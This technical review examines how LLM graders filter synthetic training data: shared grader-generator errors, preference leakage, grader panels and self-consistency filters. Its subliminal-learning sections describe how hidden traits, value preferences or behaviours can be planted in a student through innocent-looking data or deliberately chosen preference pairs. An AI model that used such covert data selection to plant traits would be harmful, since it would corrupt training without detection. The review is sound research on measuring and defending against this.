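In the simplest test, people label a random sample of perhaps 300 conversations from the pool without seeing the grader's scores, then sort the bad ones by type of fault. The developer then calculates the grader's pass rate for each type. In the worked example, a typical sample would contain 120 bad conversations, 30 of them with the shared fault. The grader would pass 27 of those 30 (90%) and 9 of the other 90 (10%). The overall pass rate of 30% hides this difference, which is large enough to see even in a fairly small sample.

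The sample should come from the pool before filtering. A sample of the conversations the grader kept would show which faults got through, but not how many conversations with similar faults it caught.

This test doesn't explain why a fault gets through. Perhaps any grader would miss it, or perhaps this grader misses it because of its similarity to the generator. A different grader is more likely to help in the second case. To find out, a developer can combine the swap from Roytburg and colleagues with the cross-checking from Jin and colleagues:

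1. Choose prompts like those in the pool whose answers can be checked, and collect the generator's wrong responses.
2. For the same prompts, collect wrong responses from other models. Separate those that make the same mistake as the generator from those that make a different one.
3. Have the grader score every response on its own, using the planned rubric and cutoff, with no information about the author.
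4. Repeat the scoring with a second grader from another family, at a cutoff that makes it about equally strict.

Here are some invented results, showing the percentage of wrong responses that each grader passes.

| Wrong response | Grader being tested | Second grader |
|---|---|---|
| Generator's mistake, in its own words | 45% | 27% |
| Same mistake, by another model | 40% | 25% |
| Different mistake, by another model | 20% | 18% |

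The top two rows have the same mistake, so the difference between them measures the effect of style. It is 5 points for the grader being tested and 2 for the second grader, so 3 points are specific to the tested grader. The difference between the bottom two rows measures the effect of the mistake itself, and is 20 points for the tested grader and 7 for the second. Some mistakes are more convincing to everyone, so the second grader's 7 points are subtracted. The remaining 13 points suggest that the tested grader shares the generator's mistakes.

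In this case, rewriting the conversations in a neutral style would achieve little, while changing the grader might prevent many of the false passes. If both graders had passed 40% of the responses in the middle row and 20% in the bottom row, switching to the second grader would not help. The developer would then need people, reference answers or another kind of check to catch that type of fault.

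Such estimates need a lot of data. With 100 responses in each row, the 13-point figure would have a margin of error of roughly ±17 points, and with 400, about ±8. Samples of that size are practical for mathematics, coding and multiple-choice questions, because a program can check the answers. For advice and other open-ended conversations, people have to find the mistakes, so a developer may have to use the simpler test.

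Mistakes planted by a different model are a poor substitute for the generator's own. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026), a mathematical analysis of repeated checking, points out that a checker can catch random errors very well and still miss the ones a particular generator tends to make. The planted flaws in *RankJudge*, for example, all came from GPT-5.5. They are useful for comparing graders in general, but a grader's results on them may not predict how often it will pass another generator's mistakes.

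The second grader probably also shares some of the generator's mistakes, so the comparison is likely to underestimate the problem. A third model that labels the responses could make the same mistakes. Where possible, the labels should come from a source other than a model, such as a worked solution, a program's test results or an expert who has checked the facts.

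## How the generator's traits and the grader's preferences reach the student

A student learns the generator's style along with its answers. A grader related to the generator may rate that style too highly, so developers who also use the grader to evaluate the student can get inflated scores. This is called preference leakage. It differs from self-preference, in which a grader overrates its own text.

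### Measuring preference leakage

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts from the public UltraFeedback collection. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B separately on each set of answers, producing three versions of each student. Both students started as raw pre-trained models, so that no earlier fine-tuning on another model's answers could affect the results. The three generators then acted as graders and compared the versions in pairs on two sets of test questions, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

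Suppose student A learned from grader a's answers and student B from grader b's. Let W(A, a) be the percentage of comparisons that A wins against B when a is the grader. Then:

average for A = (W(A, a) + W(A, b)) / 2

excess for A = (W(A, a) − average for A) / average for A

preference leakage score = (excess for A + excess for B) / 2

If each grader gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other grader gives that student 40%, the student's average win rate is 50%. Its own grader's figure is 10 points above that average, so the score is 10/50, or 20%. If one student is better, both graders give it a high win rate and the score stays near zero.

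In one real case, GPT-4o's student won 55.1% of the time on AlpacaEval 2.0 with GPT-4o as the grader and 36.8% with Gemini. The first figure is 9.15 points above their average of 45.95%, an excess of 19.9%. Gemini's student won 63.2% of the time with Gemini as the grader and 44.9% with GPT-4o, an excess of 16.9%. The score is the average of the two excesses, 18.4%. Each student came out ahead when its own teacher was the grader, so developers using different graders would have drawn opposite conclusions about which student was better.

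The table shows the average score over both test sets, including three pairs from a later experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Pair of graders | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
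| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5% | 0.9% |

GPT-4o and Llama showed almost no leakage with either student. This doesn't prove that both were fair, because the score only measures how far two graders disagree in favour of their own students. If Llama liked GPT-4o's style as much as GPT-4o did, the score would also be near zero. There is some evidence that this happened. When three people judged answers to 100 of the questions, GPT-4o still favoured its own students compared with the human verdicts, though less than Gemini did, and Llama favoured its own the least.

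Leakage also varied by type of question. It was lowest for mathematics and higher for programming and writing, possibly because the grader relies more on style when there is no single right answer to check.

### How closely related the models must be

The grader doesn't have to be the same model as the generator. Li and colleagues tested several relationships between the two, with Mistral 7B as the student and GPT and Gemini models as graders.

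| Relationship between generator and grader | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator trained on the grader's answers, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Generator trained on the grader's answers, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the second and third rows, a Mistral model fine-tuned on GPT-4o's or Gemini's answers wrote the training data for a new Mistral student. The leakage was nearly as high as when the student learned directly from the grader's answers. A developer who uses a small open model as the generator may therefore get leakage from a larger model that isn't in the pipeline.

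In the last two rows, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote the data, but other models graded the students. The score was 8.9% with GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro as graders, and 2.8% with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The older graders may also have been noisier, which would pull win rates towards 50% and hide some of the leakage.

A grader trained on another model's grades can inherit that model's preferences. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that graders fine-tuned on GPT-4's judgments ranked GPT-4's answers too high. These graders rewarded vividness and depth of knowledge and overlooked serious faults such as straying off topic. The same could happen with scorers like DEITA's, which learned from ChatGPT's grades.

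Leakage also rose with the share of training data written by the related generator, with no clear threshold below which it disappeared. A filter can raise that share. If GPT-4o wrote half of the conversations in a pool, and the grader passes 90% of these and 75% of the rest, GPT-4o's share rises to about 55%.

### Style, format and recognition

To find out what the graders were responding to, Li and colleagues had Qwen3 8B rewrite the students' answers before grading. Each rewrite was meant to remove one kind of feature while keeping the meaning. Gemini 2.0 replaced Gemini 1.5, which was no longer available.

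| Answers | GPT and Gemini | Llama and Gemini | GPT and Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5% | 18.8% | 2.3% |
| Style removed | 9.0% | 14.6% | 3.3% |
| Format removed | 9.8% | 14.5% | 1.9% |
| Wording changed | 11.2% | 18.2% | 2.4% |

Removing style or format roughly halved the leakage between GPT and Gemini, but cut it by less than a quarter between Llama and Gemini. Nobody tested all three rewrites together, so the remaining leakage could come from the features each rewrite left in place or from the content of the answers.

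Paraphrasing answers before grading isn't a dependable remedy, either. In a separate test on pairs of answers that people had labelled, GPT-4 wrongly preferred answers from related students more often than it wrongly preferred those from unrelated students, by 17.8 points. With paraphrasing, the difference was 18.7 points.

The graders could not identify their own students' answers. They were right 41% to 53% of the time when shown one answer and asked whether it came from their student, and 30% to 52% of the time when asked to choose between two answers. Guessing would give about 50% in the second test. But BERT, a small text classifier trained on examples, could tell which of the three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time.

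The students' answers therefore contained recognisable traces of their generators. The graders probably failed because they had no way to know the answer. A model has no record of the datasets it has written and has usually never seen labelled examples of its students' text. It could still prefer familiar text without being able to name the source, so asking a grader whether it recognises the student is a poor test for leakage.

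### What this means for selected data

The main experiment trained students on everything the generators wrote, with no grader filtering the answers. The 23.6% therefore measures what a student picks up from its generator, not what selection by a grader would add.

The closest test of a grader's choices used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make a preferred response more likely and a rejected one less likely. Li and colleagues first fine-tuned the student on human-written data, then used DPO to train it on GPT-4o's or Gemini's choices between two responses to each prompt. Leakage averaged 5.2%, with 7.7% on Arena-Hard and 2.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0. So the grader's choices alone can pass on some of its preferences, but much less than its text does. The training method also differed, so the gap between 5.2% and 23.6% can't be attributed entirely to the source of the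 text.

No published study appears to have measured preference leakage after ordinary fine-tuning on conversations that a grader selected. A simple experiment would have two graders each select the same number of conversations from one pool, train one copy of a student on each selection, and have both graders compare the two trained copies. The formula above would then give the leakage from selection alone.

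The existing numbers are a poor guide to how much leakage distorts a comparison between selected data and a random sample. If the selected data and the random sample come from the same generator, both students learn its style, and the grader's preference for that style largely cancels out. In AlpaGasus, for example, text-davinci-003 wrote the training answers for both students. The comparison could still favour the selected data if GPT-4, which graded the students, shared ChatGPT's preferences, because ChatGPT chose the examples.

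### Subliminal learning

Style leaves traces that a classifier can find in a single answer. Some traits can pass to a student through data with no visible sign of them, which Cloud and colleagues called subliminal learning in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the basic experiment:

1. Give the generator a system prompt (a standing instruction) saying that it loves cats.
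2. Ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. Discard every response that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. Fine-tune a student on the remaining lists, without the prompt about cats.
5. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often names cats, even though its training data contained only numbers. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that the format filter in the original study removed 23 to 38% of the number data, yet the student still picked up the trait. When the generator and student shared a base model, Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and for some animals in Qwen2.5 7B.

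One explanation is that the prompt about cats slightly changes which numbers the generator is likely to write. A single list gives almost no information about the preference, but the small differences can add up when the student trains on thousands of lists. Nief and colleagues cite evidence that the effect depends on the tokens where the generator and the student would make different predictions. Leaving those tokens out of the loss removed the effect.

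A grader that reads one conversation at a time can't catch this, because the pattern exists only across many examples. Each list is a correct answer to its prompt and deserves full marks under any sensible rubric, so there is no particular reason to expect a higher cutoff to remove the pattern.

The same thing can happen with ordinary language. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) trained students on faithful paraphrases of unrelated text, written by a model with a favourite animal. The students' preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 points, despite strict filtering and a check by a second grader. It rose by 18.1 points even when the text contradicted the preference. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) found that students picked up a generator's value preferences from its answers to MMLU questions. A developer would worry more about this than about a favourite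 animal.

### How fragile the effect is

Subliminal learning doesn't always happen. Nief and colleagues argue that it is a side effect of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the model's weights and leaves the originals unchanged. In their tests, the effect was strongest with additions of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. They found no effect in Llama 3.1, or in Qwen when the trait was a preference for dolphins.

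The transfer also depended on the system prompt. A Qwen student trained on data from a wolf-loving generator mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training. With an empty prompt, the highest rate at any size of addition was 13.1%, compared with 8.9% before training.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) disagrees about the cause. It tested base models instead of chat models and found subliminal learning without low-rank additions, and also between models with different starting weights, training text, sizes and architectures. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026), transfer between different models was weaker and less stable than within one model. Current evidence therefore suggests that a student from another family is safer, but it can still pick up the generator's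 traits.

Repeated training on model-written data does not usually strengthen a trait. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, traits that reached the first student faded slowly across later students. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) found that amplification was rare under ordinary fine-tuning and tended to come with incoherent output. Repeated DPO was more worrying because it could strengthen a bias while the model still worked normally.

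Since reading the conversations doesn't help, *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests tracking where data came from and testing the generator itself for unwanted traits. Another option is to analyse the whole dataset. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) presents SALVE, a method that can recover a prompt describing the hidden trait from the training data.

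### Traits that pass through a grader's choices

A grader can also pass on a trait without writing any of the training text. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral Qwen2.5 7B student write five number lists for each prompt. The grader was a second copy of the model, with a prompt saying that it loved a certain animal. The team calculated how much the animal prompt raised the probability of the numbers in each list, and chose the list with the largest increase.

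The table shows how much the student's preference for the animal changed compared with a control. The paper doesn't state the units, but they are probably percentage points.

| Training | Cat | Lion | Panda |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the chosen lists | +0.90 | +1.98 | +1.04 |
| Fine-tuning on the lowest-ranked lists | −0.32 | −0.28 | −0.31 |
| DPO with both | +5.47 | +9.51 | +0.29 |

The first row comes closest to testing selection directly, and the effect is small. The grader was also unusual in that it didn't state its choice in words. When Magistrali and colleagues had the grader do so, as graders normally do, the results were weaker and often went in the wrong direction.

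Selection can have a much larger effect if someone designs it for that purpose. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, score a response r to a prompt p by how much a system prompt s raises its log probability:

score = log P(r | s, p) − log P(r | p)

One method for selecting preference pairs subtracts the rejected response's score from the preferred response's score and keeps the pairs with the largest differences. With a system prompt that asked for Spanish, it selected pairs from a dataset that contained no Spanish, and a student trained on those pairs replied in Spanish. The selected data also had this effect on students with other architectures, so using a different base model would not have prevented it.

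Aden-Ali and colleagues' explanation is that most examples correlate slightly, positively or negatively, with any given behaviour, and choosing many with a positive correlation adds up to a strong push. An ordinary grader selects for quality, so any such push should be weaker. They also expect the method to work less well on plain fine-tuning data, which tends to be less varied than preference pairs.

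A grader's preferences may also reach the student through reinforcement learning, in which the student writes responses and learns to make the high-scoring ones more likely. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used graders with a favourite animal to score invented syllables or numbers. The preference reached small students in 17 of 48 settings, though the shifts were slight, and Kim and Choi detected no transfer from graders in another model family.

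A grader's doubts about a topic may matter more in practice than its knowledge of individual answers. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". In a training set of 750 questions, one strict grader rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. On questions outside the training set, Llama 3.1 8B then refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had previously known. When the team blocked the words "I don't know", the model gave the right capital for 94% of those it had refused. By contrast, the graders' knowledge of individual answers corrected only about one new answer in a hundred.

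A filter drops rejected answers without training the student against them, so its effect on a topic should be milder. But if the grader passes refusals on that topic, the student could learn mostly refusals. Yue and Vance recommend scoring a sample of known correct answers before training and counting the rejections by type of question, which is just as easy to do before filtering a pool.

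## Choosing graders that err independently

A developer who doesn't trust one grader alone can use several and take a majority vote. This helps when the graders make different mistakes, because the majority will usually outvote a grader that is wrong, but it doesn't correct mistakes that most of the graders share.

In the worked example, each grader passes 90% of the 6,000 good conversations and 30% of the 4,000 bad ones, and the developer keeps the conversations that most graders pass. The table compares independent errors with the shared fault from earlier, where every grader passes 90% of the 1,000 bad conversations that contain the fault and 10% of the other 3,000.

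| | One grader | Three graders | Nine graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good conversations kept | 5,400 | 5,832 | 5,995 |
| Bad ones kept, independent errors | 1,200 | 864 | 395 |
| Precision, independent errors | 82% | 87% | 94% |
| Bad ones kept, shared fault | 1,200 | 1,056 | 1,002 |
| Precision, shared fault | 82% | 85% | 86% |

Nine graders remove two-thirds of the bad conversations that one grader would keep if their errors are independent, but only a sixth if they share the fault. Voting makes grading worse on the 1,000 conversations that contain the fault, where one grader passes 900 and a majority of nine passes 999. Adding more graders with the same fault would not raise precision above 86%.

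### The formula for effective votes

A formula that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys gives the number of independent votes that would carry as much information as a panel. For k graders:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation)

If each vote has variance v and every pair of votes has correlation r, the average of k votes has variance v(1 + (k − 1)r)/k. The average of n independent votes has variance v/n. Setting the two equal gives n = k/(1 + (k − 1)r), the number of independent votes whose average has the same variance as the average of k correlated votes.

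To measure whether graders err independently, the developer records a 1 for every item a grader gets wrong and a 0 for every item it gets right, then calculates the correlation between each pair of graders' lists. This requires human labels or known answers. Correlating the graders' scores wouldn't show this, because two perfect graders would also agree on everything.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 between graders on one dataset. For three graders, this gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.391), or about 1.7 effective votes. For nine, it gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. A panel of any size with this average correlation cannot exceed 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Three graders with a correlation of 0.20 would provide about 2.1 effective votes, almost as many as the nine.

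Effective votes measure independence, not accuracy. Three graders that flip coins would have three effective votes and be useless.

### Nine graders tested against human labels

Kohli's panel had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On MNLI and SNLI, the graders decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. On AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two explanations. These three datasets had 100 human labels per item, and Kohli took the most common label as correct. The graders also chose the better of two responses on RewardBench, a preference test with known answers. Kohli used 1,000 items from each source.

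| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Accuracy of the panel | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single grader | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted accuracy with independent errors | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The panel beat its best member only on MNLI, by 0.2 points, which is within the noise. On the other three tests it did 2.5 to 6.5 points worse than its best member. Kohli also tried weighting the votes by accuracy and estimating each grader's reliability from the pattern of votes. Neither method closed more than about a tenth of the gap between the panel's score and the score predicted if the graders' errors were independent.

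On MNLI, all nine graders agreed on 319 items, and their answer was right 90.9% of the time. If their errors had been independent, it would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. Agreement was still some evidence that an answer was right, because the panel was right on only 63.1% of the items where at least one grader disagreed.

Some of the correlation comes from the items themselves. A panel that Kohli simulated by drawing ten of the human labels for each item had only 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, probably because some items are ambiguous to everyone. But difficulty doesn't explain most of the models' correlation. When Kohli shuffled each grader's errors among items of similar difficulty, the average correlation on MNLI fell from 0.391 to 0.060.

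Choosing graders from different companies helped less than one might expect. The two OpenAI models had a correlation of 0.437 on MNLI, but the highest correlation, 0.603, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A panel with only the best model from each of the seven families had 1.93 effective votes, fewer than the full panel. Asking the graders to reason first raised the average correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

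Three of these tests involved classifying short texts, and RewardBench involved choosing between responses. None involved scoring a whole conversation. Graders might err more independently on long conversations, where each could notice different faults, or less independently if they all favour the same fluent style. The exact figure of two votes may therefore not apply to conversations, but a developer should not assume that three graders provide three independent votes.

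### What a panel is still good for

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) reported an earlier and more favourable result. A panel of three small models, Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5, graded answers to factual questions against a reference answer. The table shows each grader's agreement with people, measured by kappa.

| Grader | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
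|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Best member of the panel | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel of three | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three sets and cost a seventh to an eighth as much. Part of its lead came from a poor prompt for GPT-4. Telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions from 0.627 to 0.725, which was still below the panel's but about level with GPT-3.5's.

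Kohli replies that a panel naturally beats its average member, but not necessarily its best one. This slightly understates the earlier result, since the panel also beat its best member on two of the three sets, though by at most 0.014. The two studies otherwise agree. In Kohli's data, the nine graders averaged 67.5% on MNLI and the panel scored 72.0%, so using the panel was clearly better than picking a grader at random.

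A developer needs human labels or known answers to identify the best grader. Without them, a panel is a reasonable protection against choosing a bad one. A panel can also balance out graders' preferences for particular generators. When Verga and colleagues compared graders' scores for several models with human scores, the panel's errors varied least from model to model, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5 as the grader.

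### Choosing members for their different mistakes

Making the panel much larger doesn't solve the problem. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 models on the same kinds of language task and found that together they were worth only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. Changing the membership worked better. They started with the five or seven most accurate graders and swapped out at most two, replacing strong models that made similar mistakes with models ranked between 15th and 32nd. This raised accuracy in all eight cases, by 0.1 to 1.1 points. A weaker grader can therefore be the better addition, though the gains were small and finding the swaps required human labels.

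Suppose people have labelled 300 conversations and found 120 bad ones, and a developer wants a second grader to use alongside grader A, which passes 36 of the bad ones. Grader B passes only 24, but A also passes 22 of those. Grader C passes 36, and A also passes 12 of those. If the developer keeps only conversations that both graders pass, 22 bad ones get through with A and B, and 12 with A and C. Grader C is the better partner for A even though it is less accurate than B on the bad conversations, provided that it doesn't reject many more good ones.

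### Graders with a different design

A model built differently might make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested this by comparing two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three inexpensive language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on items that people had graded. A decision model returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. Four of the seven sets of items with graded scales contained dialogue.

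The study took each decision model's 12 most confident errors on each of these seven sets, 84 per model, and checked whether the language models gave the same wrong answers. They repeated Jev's wrong answers in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%). The expected rate was 50.3%, based on how often each language model gave that answer to other items with the same criterion and human label. They repeated the Decider's wrong answers in 86.5% of verdicts, compared with an expected 47.9%.

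Some of these errors are debatable. Among items rated by several people, the raters disagreed with each other on 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors. The Decider is also a fine-tuned version of Qwen3.8-27B, so it is built on a language model despite its different output format. Even so, the results give little reason to expect a decision model to catch what a language model misses.

Decision models are more useful for saving money. The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much, and in most comparisons they were not significantly more accurate. A decision model could grade the items it is confident about and send the rest to a language model. In the main tests, this matched the best language model for less than half its cost on six or seven of the nine sets. But no such combination with these inexpensive models beat the best single grader by more than 2.7 points. The decision model never sends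 its confident mistakes for a second check.

### Training one scorer on several graders

Running a panel on every conversation is expensive, so Tang, Feng and colleagues trained a small model on a panel's verdicts in *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple Judges* (2025). Five graders, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, compared about 11,000 pairs of Chinese conversations. The resulting model, MTDEval, adds a small trained component to an 8-billion-parameter model and scores a conversation in about 0.10 seconds, while Llama 3 8B took 0.41 seconds to write out a grade on the same hardware.

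MTDEval did better than versions trained on any one of the five graders. When ties were excluded, it picked the conversation people preferred in 81.9% of pairs of everyday conversations, compared with 80.7% for the best large model tested. It was weaker at pointwise scoring on MT-Bench, where its scores correlated with human scores at 0.59, compared with 0.71 for GPT-4o. This weaker agreement may be acceptable when there is a very large pool of conversations to grade.

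The training method estimates how often each grader picks the better conversation and gives more weight to the reliable ones. These estimates assume that the graders' mistakes are independent once the better conversation is known. Kohli's results suggest this assumption is wrong. If all five graders prefer the same bad conversation, the method treats their agreement as strong evidence and trains the scorer to share the preference. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the graders' biases may carry over.

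### Comparing the remedies for self-preference

Several remedies target a grader's preference for familiar text. Li and colleagues tested paraphrasing and four others in their study of preference leakage. The table shows error bias, how much more often GPT-4 wrongly preferred a related student's answer than an unrelated student's, so zero is ideal.

| Remedy | Error bias |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
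| Debiasing prompt | 18.3 |
| Reasoning before the verdict | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing the answers | 18.7 |
| Automatic calibration | 20.7 |
| Calibration on held-out human labels | 7.3 |

Only the last remedy made a large difference. The test used one older grader and measured leakage instead of self-preference, but other studies have had similar results.

Using a grader from another model family removes the grader's preference for its own text and reduces leakage, but most shared mistakes remain. The new grader also needs its own test. Of the 20 models that Yang and colleagues measured, only three combined low bias for or against their own answers with at least 80% accuracy on pairs where one answer was clearly better. Llama 3.2 3B showed almost no self-preference, but only because it was guessing, with an accuracy of 51%.

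**Hiding authorship.** Chae and colleagues found that six of ten graders scored a selection higher when it was labelled as their own and lower when it was labelled as another model's. In a follow-up with research proposals, a "your own" label raised overall scores by 0.2 points out of 10 but slightly lowered scores for feasibility. Leaving the label out has no downside, but it can't remove a preference for familiar wording, and many of the studies that found self-preference had already hidden authorship.

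Rewriting conversations to remove their style reduced leakage much more for some pairs of graders than for others, and paraphrasing didn't help. Rewriting also adds a model call for every conversation, and the rewriting model can introduce or fix mistakes.

Reasoning before scoring gave only a small reduction, from 17.8 to 15.6, and Yang and colleagues found that it sometimes slightly increased self-preference. They had better results when the grader picked the better response separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority of those picks decided the winner. This cut self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four strongly biased models. The method requires pairs of responses, so it doesn't apply directly to pointwise scores.

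Calibration had the largest measured effect, but it corrects an average preference and can't identify which conversations contain a shared mistake. It is most useful when the pool comes from several generators, because with only one, raising the cutoff has much the same effect.

### An order of preference on a limited budget

1. Pay for human labels on 200 to 300 conversations from the unfiltered pool. Kohli's estimates of effective votes settled at about 200 items, and the same labels serve every later step.
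2. Remove all information about authorship from the grading prompt.
3. Try two or three graders from families other than the generator's on the labelled sample, and use the one that makes the fewest costly mistakes. A single well-chosen grader is usually a better purchase than a panel.
4. Calibrate its scores on the labels, separately for each generator if there are several and the sample is large enough.
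5. Add a second grader only if it rejects many of the bad conversations that the first one passes. It needs to score only the conversations that the first grader kept, including those far above the cutoff, because a shared mistake can receive a high score.
6. Consider style rewriting or a larger panel only if a test on the labelled sample shows a clear gain.

A developer with no budget for labels can't tell which grader is best or how strongly the graders' errors correlate. In that case, a sensible choice is to use three inexpensive graders from different families and average their scores after adjusting for differences in severity.

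## Filtering by agreement among sampled responses

With an agreement filter, a model answers the same prompt several times and the developer checks whether the answers match. If the model gives the same date for a treaty in seven of eight attempts, that date is more likely to be right than if the attempts give five different dates. The filter can catch some errors that a grader passes, because the grader sees only one response and has to spot the mistake there.

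The procedure for one prompt has four steps:

1. Sample K responses, with the temperature above zero so that they can differ.
2. Group the responses that give equivalent answers.
3. Divide the size of the largest group by K. The result is the majority share.
4. Keep the prompt if the majority share reaches a threshold, such as 0.75, and drop it otherwise.

A stored response can be wrong even when most of the samples agree with each other. If seven of eight samples date a treaty to 1648 and the stored response gives 1658, the developer should drop the stored response or replace it with one of the seven.

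In a conversation with several turns, the developer can fix the text up to and including one of the user's messages and sample only the next reply. If the model wrote the whole conversation again each time, the samples would soon be about different things. Sampling eight replies at each of five turns takes 40 responses per conversation, or 400,000 for a pool of 10,000 conversations, so it makes sense to sample only at turns where there is something definite to compare. If the fixed text contains an early misreading of the request, the sampled replies may all agree because they build on it.

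The majority share is only an estimate of how often the model gives an answer. Suppose a model gives its most common answer 60% of the time. With eight samples, that answer has about a 32% chance of appearing at least six times and so reaching a threshold of 0.75. With 32 samples, its chance of reaching the threshold falls to about 6%.

### From answering questions to choosing training data

The idea began as a way to get better answers from a trained model. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, sampled 40 worked solutions to each problem and took the most common final answer. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 540B on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. They hypothesized that correct solutions tend to reach the same answer by different reasoning, while mistaken ones are less likely to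 agree. Weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to the solution didn't help. Accuracy was 74.1% when they adjusted the probabilities for length and 59.9% when they didn't.

Later that year, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, used majority voting to choose training data. PaLM 540B wrote 32 solutions to each training question, and the team kept every solution that reached the most common answer. They did not use the training questions' correct answers. In one example, a family orders a $10 appetiser and four $20 main courses and leaves a 20% tip. Two of the three solutions shown gave $108, and the third forgot the appetiser and gave $96, so the team kept only the first two. Fine-tuning on the kept solutions raised accuracy on GSM8K from 74.4% to 82.1%, with majority voting at test time in both cases.

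Huang and colleagues kept questions even when few sampled solutions agreed on the majority answer, but those questions had less weight in the training data. A question with 30 matching solutions contributed six times as many examples as one with five. The researchers also found that answers with more votes were more often right.

Later methods added a threshold. *DS²-Instruct* (2026), which creates training data for specialised fields, drops an instruction if its most common answer gets too few votes. It treats varied answers as a sign that the instruction is ambiguous or badly written.

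### Checking the majority against a stored answer

Many synthetic questions come with an answer from the model that wrote them. *CoT-Self-Instruct* (Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) uses that answer as an extra check. A model studies two example questions, reasons about how to write a similar one, and produces a new question with its answer. It then solves the question K times without seeing that answer. The method drops the example if the most common solution differs from the original answer.

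The stored answer is stronger evidence than one more sampled answer, because the model worked it out while designing the problem and had information that the finished question leaves out. A mismatch between the stored and sampled answers can mean that the stored answer is wrong, or that the question is too hard for the model to solve reliably.

The team compared this with two other filters on 5,000 questions written by Qwen3 4B. One, plain self-consistency filtering, dropped questions with a majority share below 0.5, and the other used a reward model's scores. The student, Qwen3 4B Base, then trained on the questions each filter kept. The table shows its average accuracy on four mathematics and science tests, including a comparison in which every training set had 893 questions.

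| Filter | Questions kept | Accuracy | Accuracy with 893 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,000 | 53.0% | 50.9% |
| Majority share of at least 0.5 | 4,034 | 55.1% | 52.7% or 53.1% |
| Reward model scores | 2,419 | 56.2% | 52.7% or 53.1% |
| Majority matches the stored answer | 2,926 | 57.2% | 54.2% |

At equal size, checking against the stored answer beat no filtering by 3.3 points and plain self-consistency by 1.1 or 1.5, depending on which of the paper's tables is correct, since two of them attach the figures 52.7% and 53.1% to opposite filters. The gain over no filtering is convincing. The gain over self-consistency is small, and in the main results a single test, the AMC 23 set of competition problems, supplied about 60% of the improvement from 53.0% to 57.2%.

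The check depends on the quality of the stored answers. When the model wrote its answers without reasoning first, only 646 of 5,000 matched the majority, compared with 2,926 when it reasoned. Many of the other 4,354 questions were probably sound but had bad answers. A developer who sees such a low pass rate should try replacing the answers before discarding the questions.

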